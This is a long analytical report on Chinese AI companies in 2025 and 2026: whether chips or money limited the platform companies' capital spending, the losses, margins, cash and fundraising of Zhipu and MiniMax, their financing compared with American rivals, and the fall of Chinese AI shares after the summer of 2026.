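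A model developer and a chip industry analyst can disagree about whether money or chips was the tighter limit. A developer with more money can outbid its rivals, so to each developer the problem looks like a lack of money. But when the factories are full and foreign sellers need a licence, giving every developer more money mostly makes the sellers richer. *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) reports, for example, that the memory manufacturer CXMT kept raising its prices in 2026 and refused when Huawei asked for relief.

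A better test is how spending changes when chip supply changes. If companies spend much more as soon as chips arrive, they had the money and lacked the chips. Chips are also the limit if a supplier drops out and companies can't spend its share of their budget elsewhere.

### Tencent's unspent money in 2025

Tencent in 2025 is a clear case in which money was not the tighter limit. Its capital spending in the third quarter was 13.0 billion yuan, 24 percent less than a year earlier, according to Tencent (2025). Its free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital spending, was 58.5 billion yuan in the same quarter. It could therefore have spent five and a half times as much without drawing on the 493 billion yuan it held in cash.

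Tencent told investors that it would spend less in 2025 than planned because of AI chip availability, and that its strategy had not changed, according to Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Its quarterly spending fell, but it still spent more in 2025 as a whole than in 2024.

On the same conference call, however, Tencent's executives said that the company had enough AI chips for the time being, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2025). But Yicai Global's *Tencent's Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reported that the supply of chips was limiting the growth of Tencent's cloud business in mainland China. Tencent probably had enough chips for its own products but couldn't meet all the demand from customers who wanted to rent them.

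Alibaba operated in the same country, with access to the same banks and stock exchanges, but its spending didn't dip in the same way. Rhodium Group says this is because Alibaba can produce its own chips and had better access to data centres abroad.

### Spending doubled in 2026, and chip supply probably didn't

Spending jumped when chips became easier to get in 2026, which supports McGuire's view that the shortage had held spending back. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than analysts had expected at the start of the year.

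| Billion yuan | July to September 2025 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's capital spending | 13.0 | 52.8 | 81.4 |
| Alibaba's capital spending | 31.6 | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Tencent's advance payments for computing power | – | 51 | 86 |

The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from Caixin Global and Rhodium Group. Those for the third quarter come from Ganglani and from 郑's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). Alibaba's figure for 2025 is calculated from the 60 percent growth it reported a year later, and Tencent's advance payments in the third quarter are the difference between its free cash flow with and without them.

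Rhodium Group gives three reasons for the increase: SMIC was supplying more chips, access to Nvidia's H200 seemed to be easing, and Chinese companies were using advanced chips in third countries. The H200 can't have mattered much. Before Nvidia stopped shipping, its licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion, or about 16 billion yuan, which is less than 2 percent of the year's expected spending.

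The supply of Chinese chips grew, but much more slowly than spending. Based on figures from Epoch AI, IDC and Nvidia, chips from Huawei and Nvidia added computing power equal to about 970,000 H100s in China in 2025, and about the same again in 2026, because Huawei's increase only offset Nvidia's decline. If the other Chinese designers grew at the same rate as Huawei, the total added rose by at most 15 percent while spending doubled. These rough estimates leave out smuggled and rented chips, though rent mostly counts as a running cost and so wouldn't explain higher capital spending.

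Some of the extra money went on buildings, land and ordinary servers, which Tencent includes in its capital spending. Memory had also become much more expensive. Some of the chips that companies paid for in 2026 may not arrive until 2027. So the easing of supply showed that companies had been holding back money in 2025, but it probably didn't end the shortage.

### Why the platform companies' cash ran down

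The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from an average of about 85 billion yuan per half-year in 2025 (170 billion for the full year) to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. This drop of about 100 billion yuan is Rhodium Group's best evidence that money was becoming a limit.

But much of this came from paying early. Advance payments for computing power reduced Tencent's second-quarter operating cash flow by around 51 billion yuan. Without those payments, the three companies would have had free cash flow of about 35 billion yuan for the half-year. Tencent's advance payments were larger in the third quarter, when its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, or plus 16.9 billion without them.

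Buyers usually pay long in advance when sellers can choose their customers, so the negative cash flow is partly caused by the chip shortage. A company that can pay 86 billion yuan in one quarter for computing power it hasn't yet received is not short of money.

Tencent had not run out of money by the end of September either. It had gone from net cash of 58.2 billion yuan in June to net debt of 13.7 billion, but that debt was equal to less than three weeks of its operating profit. Alibaba also had a strong cash buffer, according to Chan Ho-him.

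A rough calculation shows when money might start to matter more. In the first half of 2026 the three companies' operations brought in about 192 billion yuan, since they spent 208 billion and were 16 billion short. Suppose they bring in the same in each half of 2027, and that their capital spending, which was running at 416 billion yuan a year, grows by the 39 percent that Rhodium Group forecasts for the industry. They would then have to find

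416 × 1.39 − 384 = about 194 billion yuan ($29 billion)

from savings, lenders or shareholders. ByteDance alone borrowed about that much in September 2026, when some 30 banks lent it $29.6 billion, 虎嗅 reported. Alibaba planned to raise another $10.2 billion by selling shares in August. The real gap would probably be larger, because Tencent's spending was already well above its first-half pace by September.

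The companies could fill a gap of that size for a year or two, but not indefinitely unless AI began to pay for itself, which is why Wright's phrase "in the long run" matters. 财新's *AI融资* (2026), a column by Zhang Jiqiang, estimates that Chinese AI will need between 1.27 trillion and 3.5 trillion yuan of financing from 2026 to 2030, depending on how fast capital spending grows. Zhang thinks China's bond market could easily supply its part, at most 52 billion yuan a year.

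### Model companies were short of money first

Platform companies could pay for AI with money from their other businesses, but model companies had to raise it from investors. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which Stan cites. The American total was 23 times China's, a much wider gap than in capital spending, where the United States spent five to seven times as much. The index probably understates the Chinese total, because state guidance funds also invest in AI.

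Yap gives a similar comparison for the first quarter of 2026, with $20 billion of venture investment in China and $267 billion in the United States. Yap runs the Asian business of a finance company and argues that start-ups should use more kinds of finance, so Yap is not a neutral source, but the ratio is in line with the others.

Money was the tighter limit for most model companies in 2025. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together received only 9 billion yuan from private investors that year, 虎嗅 reported. At $35,000 per chip per year, that would have rented about 37,000 H200s for one year, with nothing left for salaries. Many Chinese data centres were short of customers, and foreign ones were free to rent to Chinese companies, so a model company with ten times the money could surely have rented far more chips.

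That changed quickly for the four best-known companies. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan, about 20 times as much as in all of 2025. DeepSeek's total funding has since passed $20 billion, including a $15 billion round backed by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, as Stan reported. The state played a small part in DeepSeek's first round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan. The national AI industry fund supplied 1 billion, compared with 20 billion from Liang himself and 10 billion from Tencent, according to 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*.

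### Price rises by companies with cash in hand

If chips had become the limit for these companies, they should have had unspent cash while turning customers away or raising prices. Zhipu raised its prices and still couldn't meet demand. But by the end of June it had also spent nearly all the money from its January listing, so chips and money probably both limited it in those months.

The evidence from DeepSeek is easier to interpret. 虎嗅 reported that the company closed its 50-billion-yuan round by the end of June, raised its prices in August and began to charge more at peak hours. Charging more at busy times makes sense for a company that can't add capacity quickly, because it moves some work to hours when chips would otherwise be idle. DeepSeek had the money to buy more chips, but two months is a short time to order, receive and install them, even without a shortage.

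Most other Chinese developers and cloud companies also raised their prices in 2026. A price rise alone doesn't prove that computing power was short, because a company may simply have noticed that its customers would pay more. Liang had told investors in May that DeepSeek could raise its prices by half, or even double them, with little effect on use. If he was right, DeepSeek's August increase would have brought in money without freeing many chips.

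Zhipu also cut a price when computing power was thought to be scarce. In August, a month after its big share sale, it released GLM-5.3 Flash and halved the price for two weeks to attract users to its own servers, Stan reported. Developers typically use the name "Flash" for small models, which need few chips per user. Zhipu may well have had capacity for more Flash users while it was short of the large clusters that its best models need.

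### Shares and bank loans against bonds

American companies faced the same pressure on their cash, on a much larger scale, and responded by selling bonds, which are loans divided into pieces that investors can buy and sell. The figures in the table are from Rhodium Group, except the interest rates, which are from 虎嗅's summary.

| | Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle |
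|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow in 2025 | 170 billion yuan ($24 billion) | $191 billion |
| Free cash flow, first half of 2026 | −16 billion yuan (−$2 billion) | $14 billion |
| Main sources of outside money | Bank loans and share sales | Long-term bonds |
| Interest on long-term debt | 2.6 to 2.8 percent (Tencent and Baidu) | 4.4 percent on average |

The five American companies raised a net $163 billion through debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. They therefore depend on bond investors, whose demand for their debt was weakening. In February investors offered nearly $5 for every dollar the big American companies wanted to borrow, but by July they offered less than $2, 虎嗅 reported. American cloud companies have also committed about $1.2 trillion to renting data centres, including more than $820 billion for leases that haven't started, according to Caixin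 Global's account of the Moody's report.

Chinese companies mostly borrow from banks, which require less disclosure than bond investors would and like to have data centres as security. The low interest rates suggest that lenders weren't worried about Tencent or Baidu, though rates are low throughout China because its economy is weak. *The AI Financial Fault Line* (Cytera, 2026) suggests that China's approach may withstand a downturn better than the American one. That is plausible for the platform companies, since a state-owned bank can extend a loan in a bad year when bond investors might refuse to lend.

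Alibaba sold a bond in 2025, and MiniMax and Zhipu sold convertible bonds in 2026, so Rhodium Group slightly overstates the case when it writes that Chinese AI companies have not yet turned to bonds. The convertible bonds, however, also depended on the stock market.

A model company has few buildings or machines to offer a bank as security. State-owned banks have started to make "token loans", based on how much computing power a company has and how many tokens its models process. The loans are typically only several million yuan each, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Banks Launch Token Loans to Fund AI Firms* (2026). Five million yuan would rent about 20 H200s for a year.

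American model companies can borrow far more than Chinese ones because richer companies back their debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt connected with Anthropic's expansion. About $35 billion of it pays for computing systems built around Google's AI chips, and the chip company Broadcom has promised to support much of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google similarly backs $15 billion of data-centre loans. Chinese model companies raised most of their money by selling shares, so a fall in the stock market would hurt them far more than it would hurt Tencent.

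Small data-centre operators are in the weakest position. More than half of the new computing centres in the first half of 2026 used finance leases, in which a leasing company buys the equipment and the operator pays for it in instalments. One operator in Sichuan sold its chips to leasing companies and rented them back to raise cash for more chips. It went bankrupt, and 15 leasing companies took losses, Huxiu (虎嗅) reported. Leasing companies are likely to be more careful now, particularly because nobody knows what a three-year-old AI chip will be worth.

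### Which companies lacked what

| Kind of company | Tighter limit in 2025 | Tighter limit from January to mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform companies | Chips | Chips, though their savings were shrinking |
| The four leading model companies | Money | Money until their summer fundraising, then mainly chips |
| Smaller AI start-ups | Money | Money |
| Small data-centre operators | Customers | Money |
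| Chip designers | Factory capacity | Factory capacity and memory |

The entry for the leading model companies in 2026 is the least certain because it is based on a few price changes and Zhipu's account of its own demand. Moonshot could still rent foreign chips, so more money would have bought it more computing power.

The platform companies spend far more than all the others combined, so the limit on them largely determined how much computing power China added. On this evidence, chips were the tighter limit for the country in both years. Rhodium Group is right that many companies were short of money, but the largest ones could still pay for all the chips they could get.

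### After the November controls

Tencent's response to the November restrictions on renting also suggests that chips were the tighter limit. The company had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, but by early December it was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting them to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. One source expected Tencent's overall spending to fall below its 2026 level, and three expected AI investment by Chinese cloud companies in general to slow. If money had been the limit, Tencent would have spent the same total with different sellers.

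Tencent's managers had said only two weeks earlier that cash spending on equipment would stay at its peak through 2027, according to 虎嗅. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might cut its spending plan and its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. Rhodium Group's forecast of 39 percent growth in 2027, made before the restrictions, now looks much too high.

Chinese chipmakers can't easily replace what the platform companies are losing. Huawei's chips cost an estimated $13,600 on average in 2026 for computing power equal to one H100. At that price, half of Tencent's 30 billion yuan, or about $2.2 billion, would buy the equivalent of about 165,000 H100s, almost a fifth of what Huawei made that year. Alibaba planned to spend more than Tencent on foreign Nvidia chips, and ByteDance is also looking for replacements. Tencent may send some of its orders to Enflame, a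 chip designer it backs, but Enflame also has to find a factory to make its chips.

The new rules also made that harder. Some Chinese chip designers had still been able to use the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for advanced chips without a separate licence for each company. AsiaOne reported that the rules ended this access, and that TSMC suspended some of the designers' orders and steered the designers towards much older processes. Those designers will now compete for production capacity at SMIC.

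The restrictions therefore make the platform companies even less likely to be limited by money. In 2027 they will probably have cash that they can't turn into computing power, and some of what they do spend will go on higher prices. Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek raised billions in the summer expecting to spend them, and may now have to keep more of the money in the bank.

Smaller companies could face tighter limits on both chips and money. They will have to pay more for scarce chips in China, and investors will be less keen to back a developer whose next model is late. Wright's prediction has its best chance of coming true around 2028, when Wu expects much higher output of Alibaba's own chips and Bernstein expects a surplus. If the chips arrive, companies will need money for several years' worth of postponed computing power, and investors will want to have seen some profits by then.

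## Whether the model companies can earn back what they raised

Zhipu and MiniMax, the two Chinese model developers with public accounts, each lost about $290 million before accounting charges in the first half of 2026, more than double its revenue. Revenue grew very fast, but the cost of serving customers used up most of the increase, and each company spent more than twice its revenue on research alone.

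The figures in the table come from the interim results of Zhipu and MiniMax, with Zhipu's converted at 6.72 yuan to the dollar.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Reported loss | $308 million | $358 million |
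| Loss before accounting charges | $292 million | $293 million |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for these companies is mostly computing power.

### Losses that cost no cash

Zhipu lost 4.72 billion yuan ($683 million) in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). MiniMax lost $1.87 billion that year on revenue of $79 million, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026).

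Most of MiniMax's loss was an accounting charge rather than cash spent. Before the listing, its investors held preferred shares that they could convert into ordinary shares or, in some circumstances, return for cash. Accounting rules treat such shares as debt. If investors paid $100 million for them and the company's estimated value doubles, the debt grows to $200 million and the company records a $100 million loss without paying anyone. The asiabits newsletter *$79 million in revenue, 236 million users, but $1.87 billion in losses* attributes $1.6 billion of MiniMax's loss to such revaluations, which leaves a loss of about $270 million. Digital Today reports that the company gave the same explanation.

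Much more of Zhipu's loss was real. It came to 3.18 billion yuan without share-based pay, listing costs and similar items.

The preferred shares turned into ordinary shares when the companies listed, and the charges stopped, which makes the results for 2026 look better than they are. Zhipu's reported loss for the first half was 12 percent smaller than a year earlier, and MiniMax's was 11 percent smaller. Before accounting charges, Zhipu's loss grew by 12 percent and MiniMax's more than doubled.

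### From installed models to pay-per-use

Zhipu used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers. Public bodies like this because their data stays on site. Telecoms companies and other public-sector customers supplied 43 percent of this revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to ChinaTalk. It says Zhipu's second-largest customer that year was almost certainly the Ningxia branch of China Telecom. Private customers included the dairy company Mengniu, which used a Zhipu model for a nutrition adviser.

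In the first half of 2026, installed models brought in 13.5 percent of Zhipu's revenue, down from 73.7 percent in 2025. Nearly all the rest came from developers and companies that use Zhipu's models over the internet, largely to write software, and pay by use or subscription. This revenue rose from 29 million yuan to 825 million in a year.

Zhipu's new business of selling the use of its models over the internet earns less profit per yuan of sales, because Zhipu has to rent the chips that produce each answer. Customers who install a model generally supply their own computers.

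| Zhipu's business | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Gross margin a year earlier | Gross margin, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use over the internet | 825 million yuan | −0.4% | 24.6% |
| Agents for companies | 56 million yuan | 64.6% | 35.6% |
| General models for companies | 67 million yuan | 58.5% | 42.3% |
| Technical services and other | 6 million yuan | 65.8% | 9.4% |

Zhipu's overall margin therefore fell even as its main business improved. The overall margin for all of 2025 was 41.0 percent, according to Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company (2513) investor relations material* (2026).

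Zhipu has described much larger improvements than these margins suggest. It said in August that its average price for developers had risen by about 101 percent since the start of the year, and that the cost of producing each token had fallen by 80 percent. In 2025 it spent about 81 yuan for every 100 yuan it earned over the internet. If both changes applied to all of that business, the same work would now bring in about 200 yuan and cost 16, for a margin above 90 percent. The reported margins may be lower because most of the improvement came late in the half-year or after it, or because the 80 percent applies to only some of Zhipu's chips. The results for the second half should show which explanation is right.

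Part of the saving comes from Chinese hardware. Zhipu runs its models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips, and its engineers found that the main difficulty was the chips' small, slow memory. They rewrote the software to move less data by doing more calculation, and say that for coding work the cost per token is now comparable to that of mainstream imported chips.

### MiniMax's apps and its foreign users

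MiniMax began by making products for consumers. Its apps include Talkie, where users chat with invented characters, and Hailuo, which makes videos. Talkie had about 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but its average customer spent $5 in that time. Apps brought in $53 million of MiniMax's $79 million of revenue in 2025, and more than 73 percent of total revenue came from outside mainland China, asiabits reported.

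In the first half of 2026, MiniMax earned more from developers and companies ($74 million) than from its apps ($43 million). Foreign revenue more than tripled to $71 million, but revenue in mainland China grew faster, so the foreign share fell to 61 percent. MiniMax and Zhipu, which started with very different customers, now compete for many of the same developers.

MiniMax compares its gross margin of 17.9 percent with 12.1 percent a year earlier and presents this as progress. But the margin for all of 2025 was 25.4 percent, so the second half of that year must have been much better than the first:

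($20.1 million − $3.7 million) ÷ ($79.0 million − $30.4 million) = 34 percent.

The margin had almost halved since then. MiniMax's interim results don't report separate margins for apps and developers, so it is unclear whether prices fell, computing power became more expensive or the growth came from less profitable customers.

### How much of the research money buys computing power

Neither company says what share of its 2026 research spending went on computing power, but their accounts allow an estimate. Zhipu paid all its staff, including those who do no research, 482 million yuan in the first half. It spent 2,131 million yuan on research, so at least 77 percent of that went on something other than pay. The same calculation for MiniMax, which spent $69 million on pay and $297 million on research, also gives 77 percent. Some of the remainder will have gone on data and other services, but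 MiniMax attributes most of the increase in its research spending to cloud services for training.

Zhipu's "compute multiplier" offers a check on how much of its research budget goes to computing power. The company defines the multiplier as revenue from use over the internet divided by spending on computing power, for both research and customers, and says it rose about 14-fold in a year. Caixin reported that Zhipu spent 1.15 billion yuan on research computing in the first half of 2025. Based on that figure, Zhipu earned about 2.5 fen (hundredths of a yuan) of this revenue per yuan of computing power then and about 35 fen a year later. That implies it spent 2.2 billion to 2.4 billion yuan on computing power in the first half of 2026. Serving customers over the internet accounts for about 0.6 billion of that. The remaining 1.6 billion to 1.8 billion would be research computing, equal to 75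 to 83 percent of the research budget.

The two companies probably spend around three-quarters of their research money on computing power. Zhipu's total spending on computing power was almost two and a half times its revenue. The firms that rent out the chips get paid whether or not the resulting models make money.

### How long the money would last

Zhipu told investors that it had used 94 percent of its listing money by the end of June, but it still had 4.5 billion yuan of cash, deposits and short-term investments. It had started the year with 2.7 billion, received about 4.4 billion from the listing and borrowed another 1.5 billion from banks. The 94 percent makes Zhipu look shorter of money than it was, because the company could count its spending against the listing money and keep the borrowed money.

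Zhipu paid out about 4.2 billion yuan in six months, twice its loss before accounting charges. It bought two companies, and its advance payments, mainly for computing power, grew by 1.1 billion yuan. The loss is therefore a poor guide to how long its cash would last.

| If the listing money had been the only money | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Received, after costs | 4.4 billion yuan | $590 million |
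| Would last, judging by the loss | 13 months | 12 months |
| Would last, judging by the cash that went out | 6 months | 9 months |

The summer fundraising removed the immediate danger. Zhipu's share sales in July and September raised about 41 billion yuan, and its convertible bonds another 20 billion. If it spends the July money by the end of 2027, as planned, and has to repay the bonds, it would have about 18 billion yuan left, enough for roughly another year at the same pace. That leaves little room for delay in reaching a profit before accounting charges, which J.P. Morgan analysts expect by 2028, according to Mo and Baptista in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*.

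MiniMax had about $3.4 billion after its HK$16 billion raise in July, or $2.5 billion if its bondholders ask for their money back. That would last three years at the rate it was spending in early 2026. If its spending doubles every year, the money would run out around the end of 2027, and its research spending has been more than doubling each year.

### Tencent and Alibaba as shareholders, landlords and rivals

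Tencent and Alibaba both invested in MiniMax before it listed, and Tencent also owns part of Zhipu. Both investors sell their own AI models and rent out computing power, so some of what they invest could come back as cloud revenue. For example, if one of them puts $100 million into a developer that spends 70 percent of the money on computing power and rents half of that power from its investor, $35 million comes back as fees.

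Investors in American AI have worried about deals like this, because a cloud company can seem to be growing when it is partly paying itself. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese case is very different, since state funds supply much of the money and companies have less cash to pass around. But the prospectuses identify cloud suppliers only by letters or descriptions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rent, if any, goes back to shareholders.

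Circular money from MiniMax and Zhipu can't explain the growth of Alibaba's cloud business. MiniMax spent at most about $324 million on computing power in the first half, counting all its cost of sales and all research spending except pay. Zhipu spent around $340 million. Even if they had rented everything from Alibaba, their combined fees of about $330 million a quarter would have equaled less than 4 percent of its recent quarterly cloud revenue of 61 billion yuan ($9.1 billion). Circular money might matter more with DeepSeek, which took 10 billion yuan from Tencent in its first round alone.

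Since the listings, most of the money has come from other investors. Buyers in Zhipu's July share sale included sovereign wealth funds and long-term investors, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise 68 billion*. If Zhipu rents chips from Tencent, it now does so with these investors' money.

The platform companies can also hurt the developers they partly own. Alibaba was among the rivals cutting prices in the summer of 2026, according to The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half loss narrows*. Alibaba can sustain low prices for longer than MiniMax because it has other businesses. Its small stake in MiniMax won't stop it from competing with the company, but does give it a share of the gains if MiniMax succeeds.

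### The rise in the shares and the sales that followed

China Daily (2026) reported that Zhipu's revenue for 2025 was slightly lower than analysts had expected and its loss almost 1 billion yuan larger. Its shares still rose enormously, and on 22 June the company was worth more than HK$1 trillion, according to *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026). Its new model had just come second to Anthropic's Fable 5 in a ranking for building websites.

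Then Anthropic withdrew Fable. *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) described the gap this left as a rare chance for Zhipu to raise money, but questioned whether the company could justify a valuation of $128 billion, about 1,200 times its 2025 revenue.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| January offer price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| Early March | – | About HK$825 |
| 22 June | About HK$2,240 | – |
| July share sale | HK$1,588 | HK$268 |
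| September share sale | HK$714 | – |

The March price for MiniMax is calculated from asiabits' report that the shares had quintupled, and the June price for Zhipu is its market value divided by the number of shares.

Early holders could not sell at the June price because Zhipu's six-month ban on their sales did not end until 8 July (The Business Times, *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong*, 2026). Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, valued the shares about to become available at $11.5 billion. The cornerstone investors had a strong reason to sell, since they had paid HK$2.98 billion for Zhipu shares that were worth about HK$47 billion at the close on 8 July.

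Zhipu announced its own share sale almost immediately, at 13 percent below the market price. The discount was worth about HK$4.7 billion to the buyers, almost as much as the company had raised in January. The 20 largest buyers took about 80 percent of the shares. *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that MiniMax sold shares and bonds in the same week, while its share price was already falling and early holders were selling.

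When Zhipu sold more shares in September, investors who had bought in July had lost 55 percent, though those who had bought in January still had six times their money. The price remained very unstable in late November and early December. 证券时报's *港股智谱涨超12%* reports that it fell more than 11 percent during trading on 25 November, rose more than 12 percent the next day and more than 20 percent the day after, and rose more than 12 percent again on 4 December.

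No bondholder had converted by the end of November. Zhipu's monthly return, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), lists the full 20.14 billion yuan as still outstanding. It also lists only Hong Kong and unlisted shares, so the company had not yet listed in Shanghai. In June, Zhipu proposed to sell between 2 and 8 percent of its enlarged share capital there, according to *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026). To raise the 15 billion yuan it wants, it would have to sell just under 5 percent at September's price, compared with less than 2 percent at the June peak.

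### How much revenue a profit would take

To break even, a company's gross profit has to cover research, marketing and administration:

revenue needed = other costs ÷ gross margin.

In the first half of 2026 these other costs were 2.41 billion yuan at Zhipu and $354 million at MiniMax.

| Revenue needed per half-year | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| At the present gross margin | 9.1 billion yuan, 10 times the actual figure | $2.0 billion, 17 times |
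| At a gross margin of 50 percent | 4.8 billion yuan, 5 times | $0.7 billion, 6 times |

Both companies grew three- to fivefold in a year and could reach these multiples if their research spending stayed the same, but neither intends to keep it flat. Even to meet J.P. Morgan's forecast of 5 billion yuan of revenue in 2026, Zhipu would have to bring in more than four times as much in the second half of the year as in the first.

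Breaking even would not repay investors. Zhipu took about 45 billion yuan from new shareholders in 2026. A 10 percent annual return on that money would require 4.5 billion yuan of profit a year. At September's share price, the whole company was worth about 300 billion yuan, and the same return on that value would require 30 billion yuan a year. Zhipu could therefore earn a good return on the cash it raised and still disappoint its shareholders.

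### Revenue and capital spending across the sector

Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese AI models bring in a combined $10.7 billion of annual recurring revenue, which is current subscription and usage income scaled up to a full year. That is less than 8 percent of the $139 billion it expects Chinese companies to spend on AI equipment and buildings in 2026. Zhipu and MiniMax together account for about a twentieth of the revenue, if their first-half sales are doubled to approximate a full year.

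The ratio is a rough test because the equipment lasts for years. If it wears out or becomes obsolete in five years, the 2026 spending works out to about $28 billion a year, and the revenue equals 38 percent of that. Companies also use much of the equipment for other work. Tencent, for instance, uses AI to choose advertisements, and the benefit appears in its advertising revenue.

The revenue has to pay for electricity, staff and research as well as equipment. If companies spend another $139 billion in 2027, the yearly cost of equipment will double to $56 billion, more than five times the present revenue. The spending could still be justified despite the 8 percent figure, but only if revenue keeps growing quickly for several years.

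Annual recurring revenue can also mislead when sales change fast. MiniMax's annual recurring revenue reached $150 million in February 2026, asiabits reported, and $400 million by April, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. At that rate, MiniMax would have taken in $100 million from April to June. Its accounts show $117 million for the first half of the year, which would leave less than $6 million a month for January to March. The February figure implies more than $12 million a month. A rate of about $300 million from April fits the accounts much better. In late May, MiniMax said only that its annual recurring revenue had more than doubled since February.

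### Foreign users and low prices

Chinese models have found many users abroad. 证券时报 reported that Zhipu's models accounted for more than 60 percent of the use of openly released models on the American data platform Databricks by early November. Before releasing GLM-5.3 Flash, Zhipu tested it anonymously on OpenRouter and OpenCode, two services that let developers choose among models. The model processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days, or about 10 trillion a day, which is more than a quarter of what Sinolytics reported for all Chinese companies in late 2025.

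This use brings in less money than one might expect from the numbers. Free downloads earn Zhipu nothing directly, so the Databricks figure is mainly evidence that developers like the models. Zhipu's own service had more than 5.8 million registered users at the end of June and earned 825 million yuan in six months, or about $21 per registered user.

Low prices are a large part of the attraction. In June, a Zhipu coding subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans, according to *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026). At that price, Zhipu needs ten subscribers to earn what Anthropic earns from one premium subscriber, and it has to find the computing power to serve all ten.

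Zhipu raised its prices in 2026 and kept growing, which is the best evidence that its customers want more than low prices. But it also launched Flash at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2, even though it says Flash performs better. Customers who switch to Flash will pay Zhipu much less for the same amount of use. Whether that helps Zhipu depends on how much more they use Flash and how few chips Flash needs.

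## What the fall in Chinese AI shares after the summer of 2026 shows

Zhipu's shares lost more than half their value between July and September 2026, and most other Chinese AI shares were falling too. The STAR 50, an index of 50 large technology companies on Shanghai's STAR Market, dropped about 40 percent in less than four months and lost some $480 billion in market value, according to *In China, the AI bubble has already burst*, a Reuters analysis from 27 October 2026 carried by The Straits Times.

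That $480 billion is more than three times what Rhodium Group expected Chinese companies to spend on AI equipment and buildings in 2026, but it wasn't money the companies had held. Investors also didn't need to withdraw nearly that much to cause the fall. Foreign investors took an estimated 90 billion yuan ($13.5 billion) out of mainland shares through the Hong Kong trading link in the third quarter, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026). The few shares traded each day set the price of all the others, so modest selling can lower the value of a whole index.

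### The peak and the latest level

Accounts of the fall date the peak to either June or July. By closing prices, the usual measure, the index peaked on 30 June at 2,207.86, according to 第一财经's *今日股市0630丨科创50指数半年大涨超60% 下半年是否仍有空间？* (2026). It probably reached its highest point during trading on 1 July, when it rose again before ending the day lower, as 钛媒体's *A股收评* records.

| Date in 2026 | STAR 50 | Compared with 30 June |
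|---|---|---|
| End of March | About 1,260 | −43% |
| 30 June | 2,207.86 | – |
| 2 July | 1,987.29 | −10% |
| Late October | About 1,325 | −40% |
| 26 November | About 1,170 | −47% |
| 27 November | About 1,346 | −39% |
| 3 December | 1,383.20 | −37% |

金融界 gives the July close in *A股收评* (2026) and the December close in its report of 3 December. The March level is calculated from the 75 percent rise between April and June reported by ChinaTechNews.com, and the two November levels from the midday price in EconoTimes' *China Growth Shares Advance as Shanghai Composite Moves Above 3,600* (2026) and the full day's gain.

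By late November the index had lost all its spring gains. 第一财经 put the index's gain for the first half of 2026 at more than 60 percent, so it must have started the year below 1,380. Someone who bought the index at the end of 2025 and held it had therefore roughly broken even by 3 December. People who bought in May, June or July, well after Tobin's report, took the heavy losses.

### How much profit the prices required

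The price-to-earnings ratio is the price of a share divided by a year's profit per share. Reuters put the STAR 50's ratio, based on past profits, at nearly 250 at its high and around 100 in late October. The ratio for the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed in New York, was 30.

If the price stays the same, the ratio comes down only when profits rise. To reach 30, profits would have to multiply by

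250 ÷ 30 = 8.3 from the peak, or

100 ÷ 30 = 3.3 from the October level.

| Yearly profit growth needed to reach a ratio of 30 | From 250 | From 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Within three years | 103% | 49% |
| Within five years | 53% | 27% |
| Within ten years | 24% | 13% |
| Within five years, with the share price rising 10 percent a year | 68% | 40% |

The last row is the most realistic, because investors buy shares hoping the price will rise. Someone who bought at the peak and wanted a return of 10 percent a year needed profits to grow more than 13-fold by the middle of 2031.

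A single company can grow that fast for a while. Cambricon's profit, for example, was on course to more than double in 2026. But many companies in this part of the market need the same scarce chip factories, so they can't all multiply their output at once. The shortage made chipmakers attractive to investors, but it also limited how quickly their profits could grow enough to justify their share prices.

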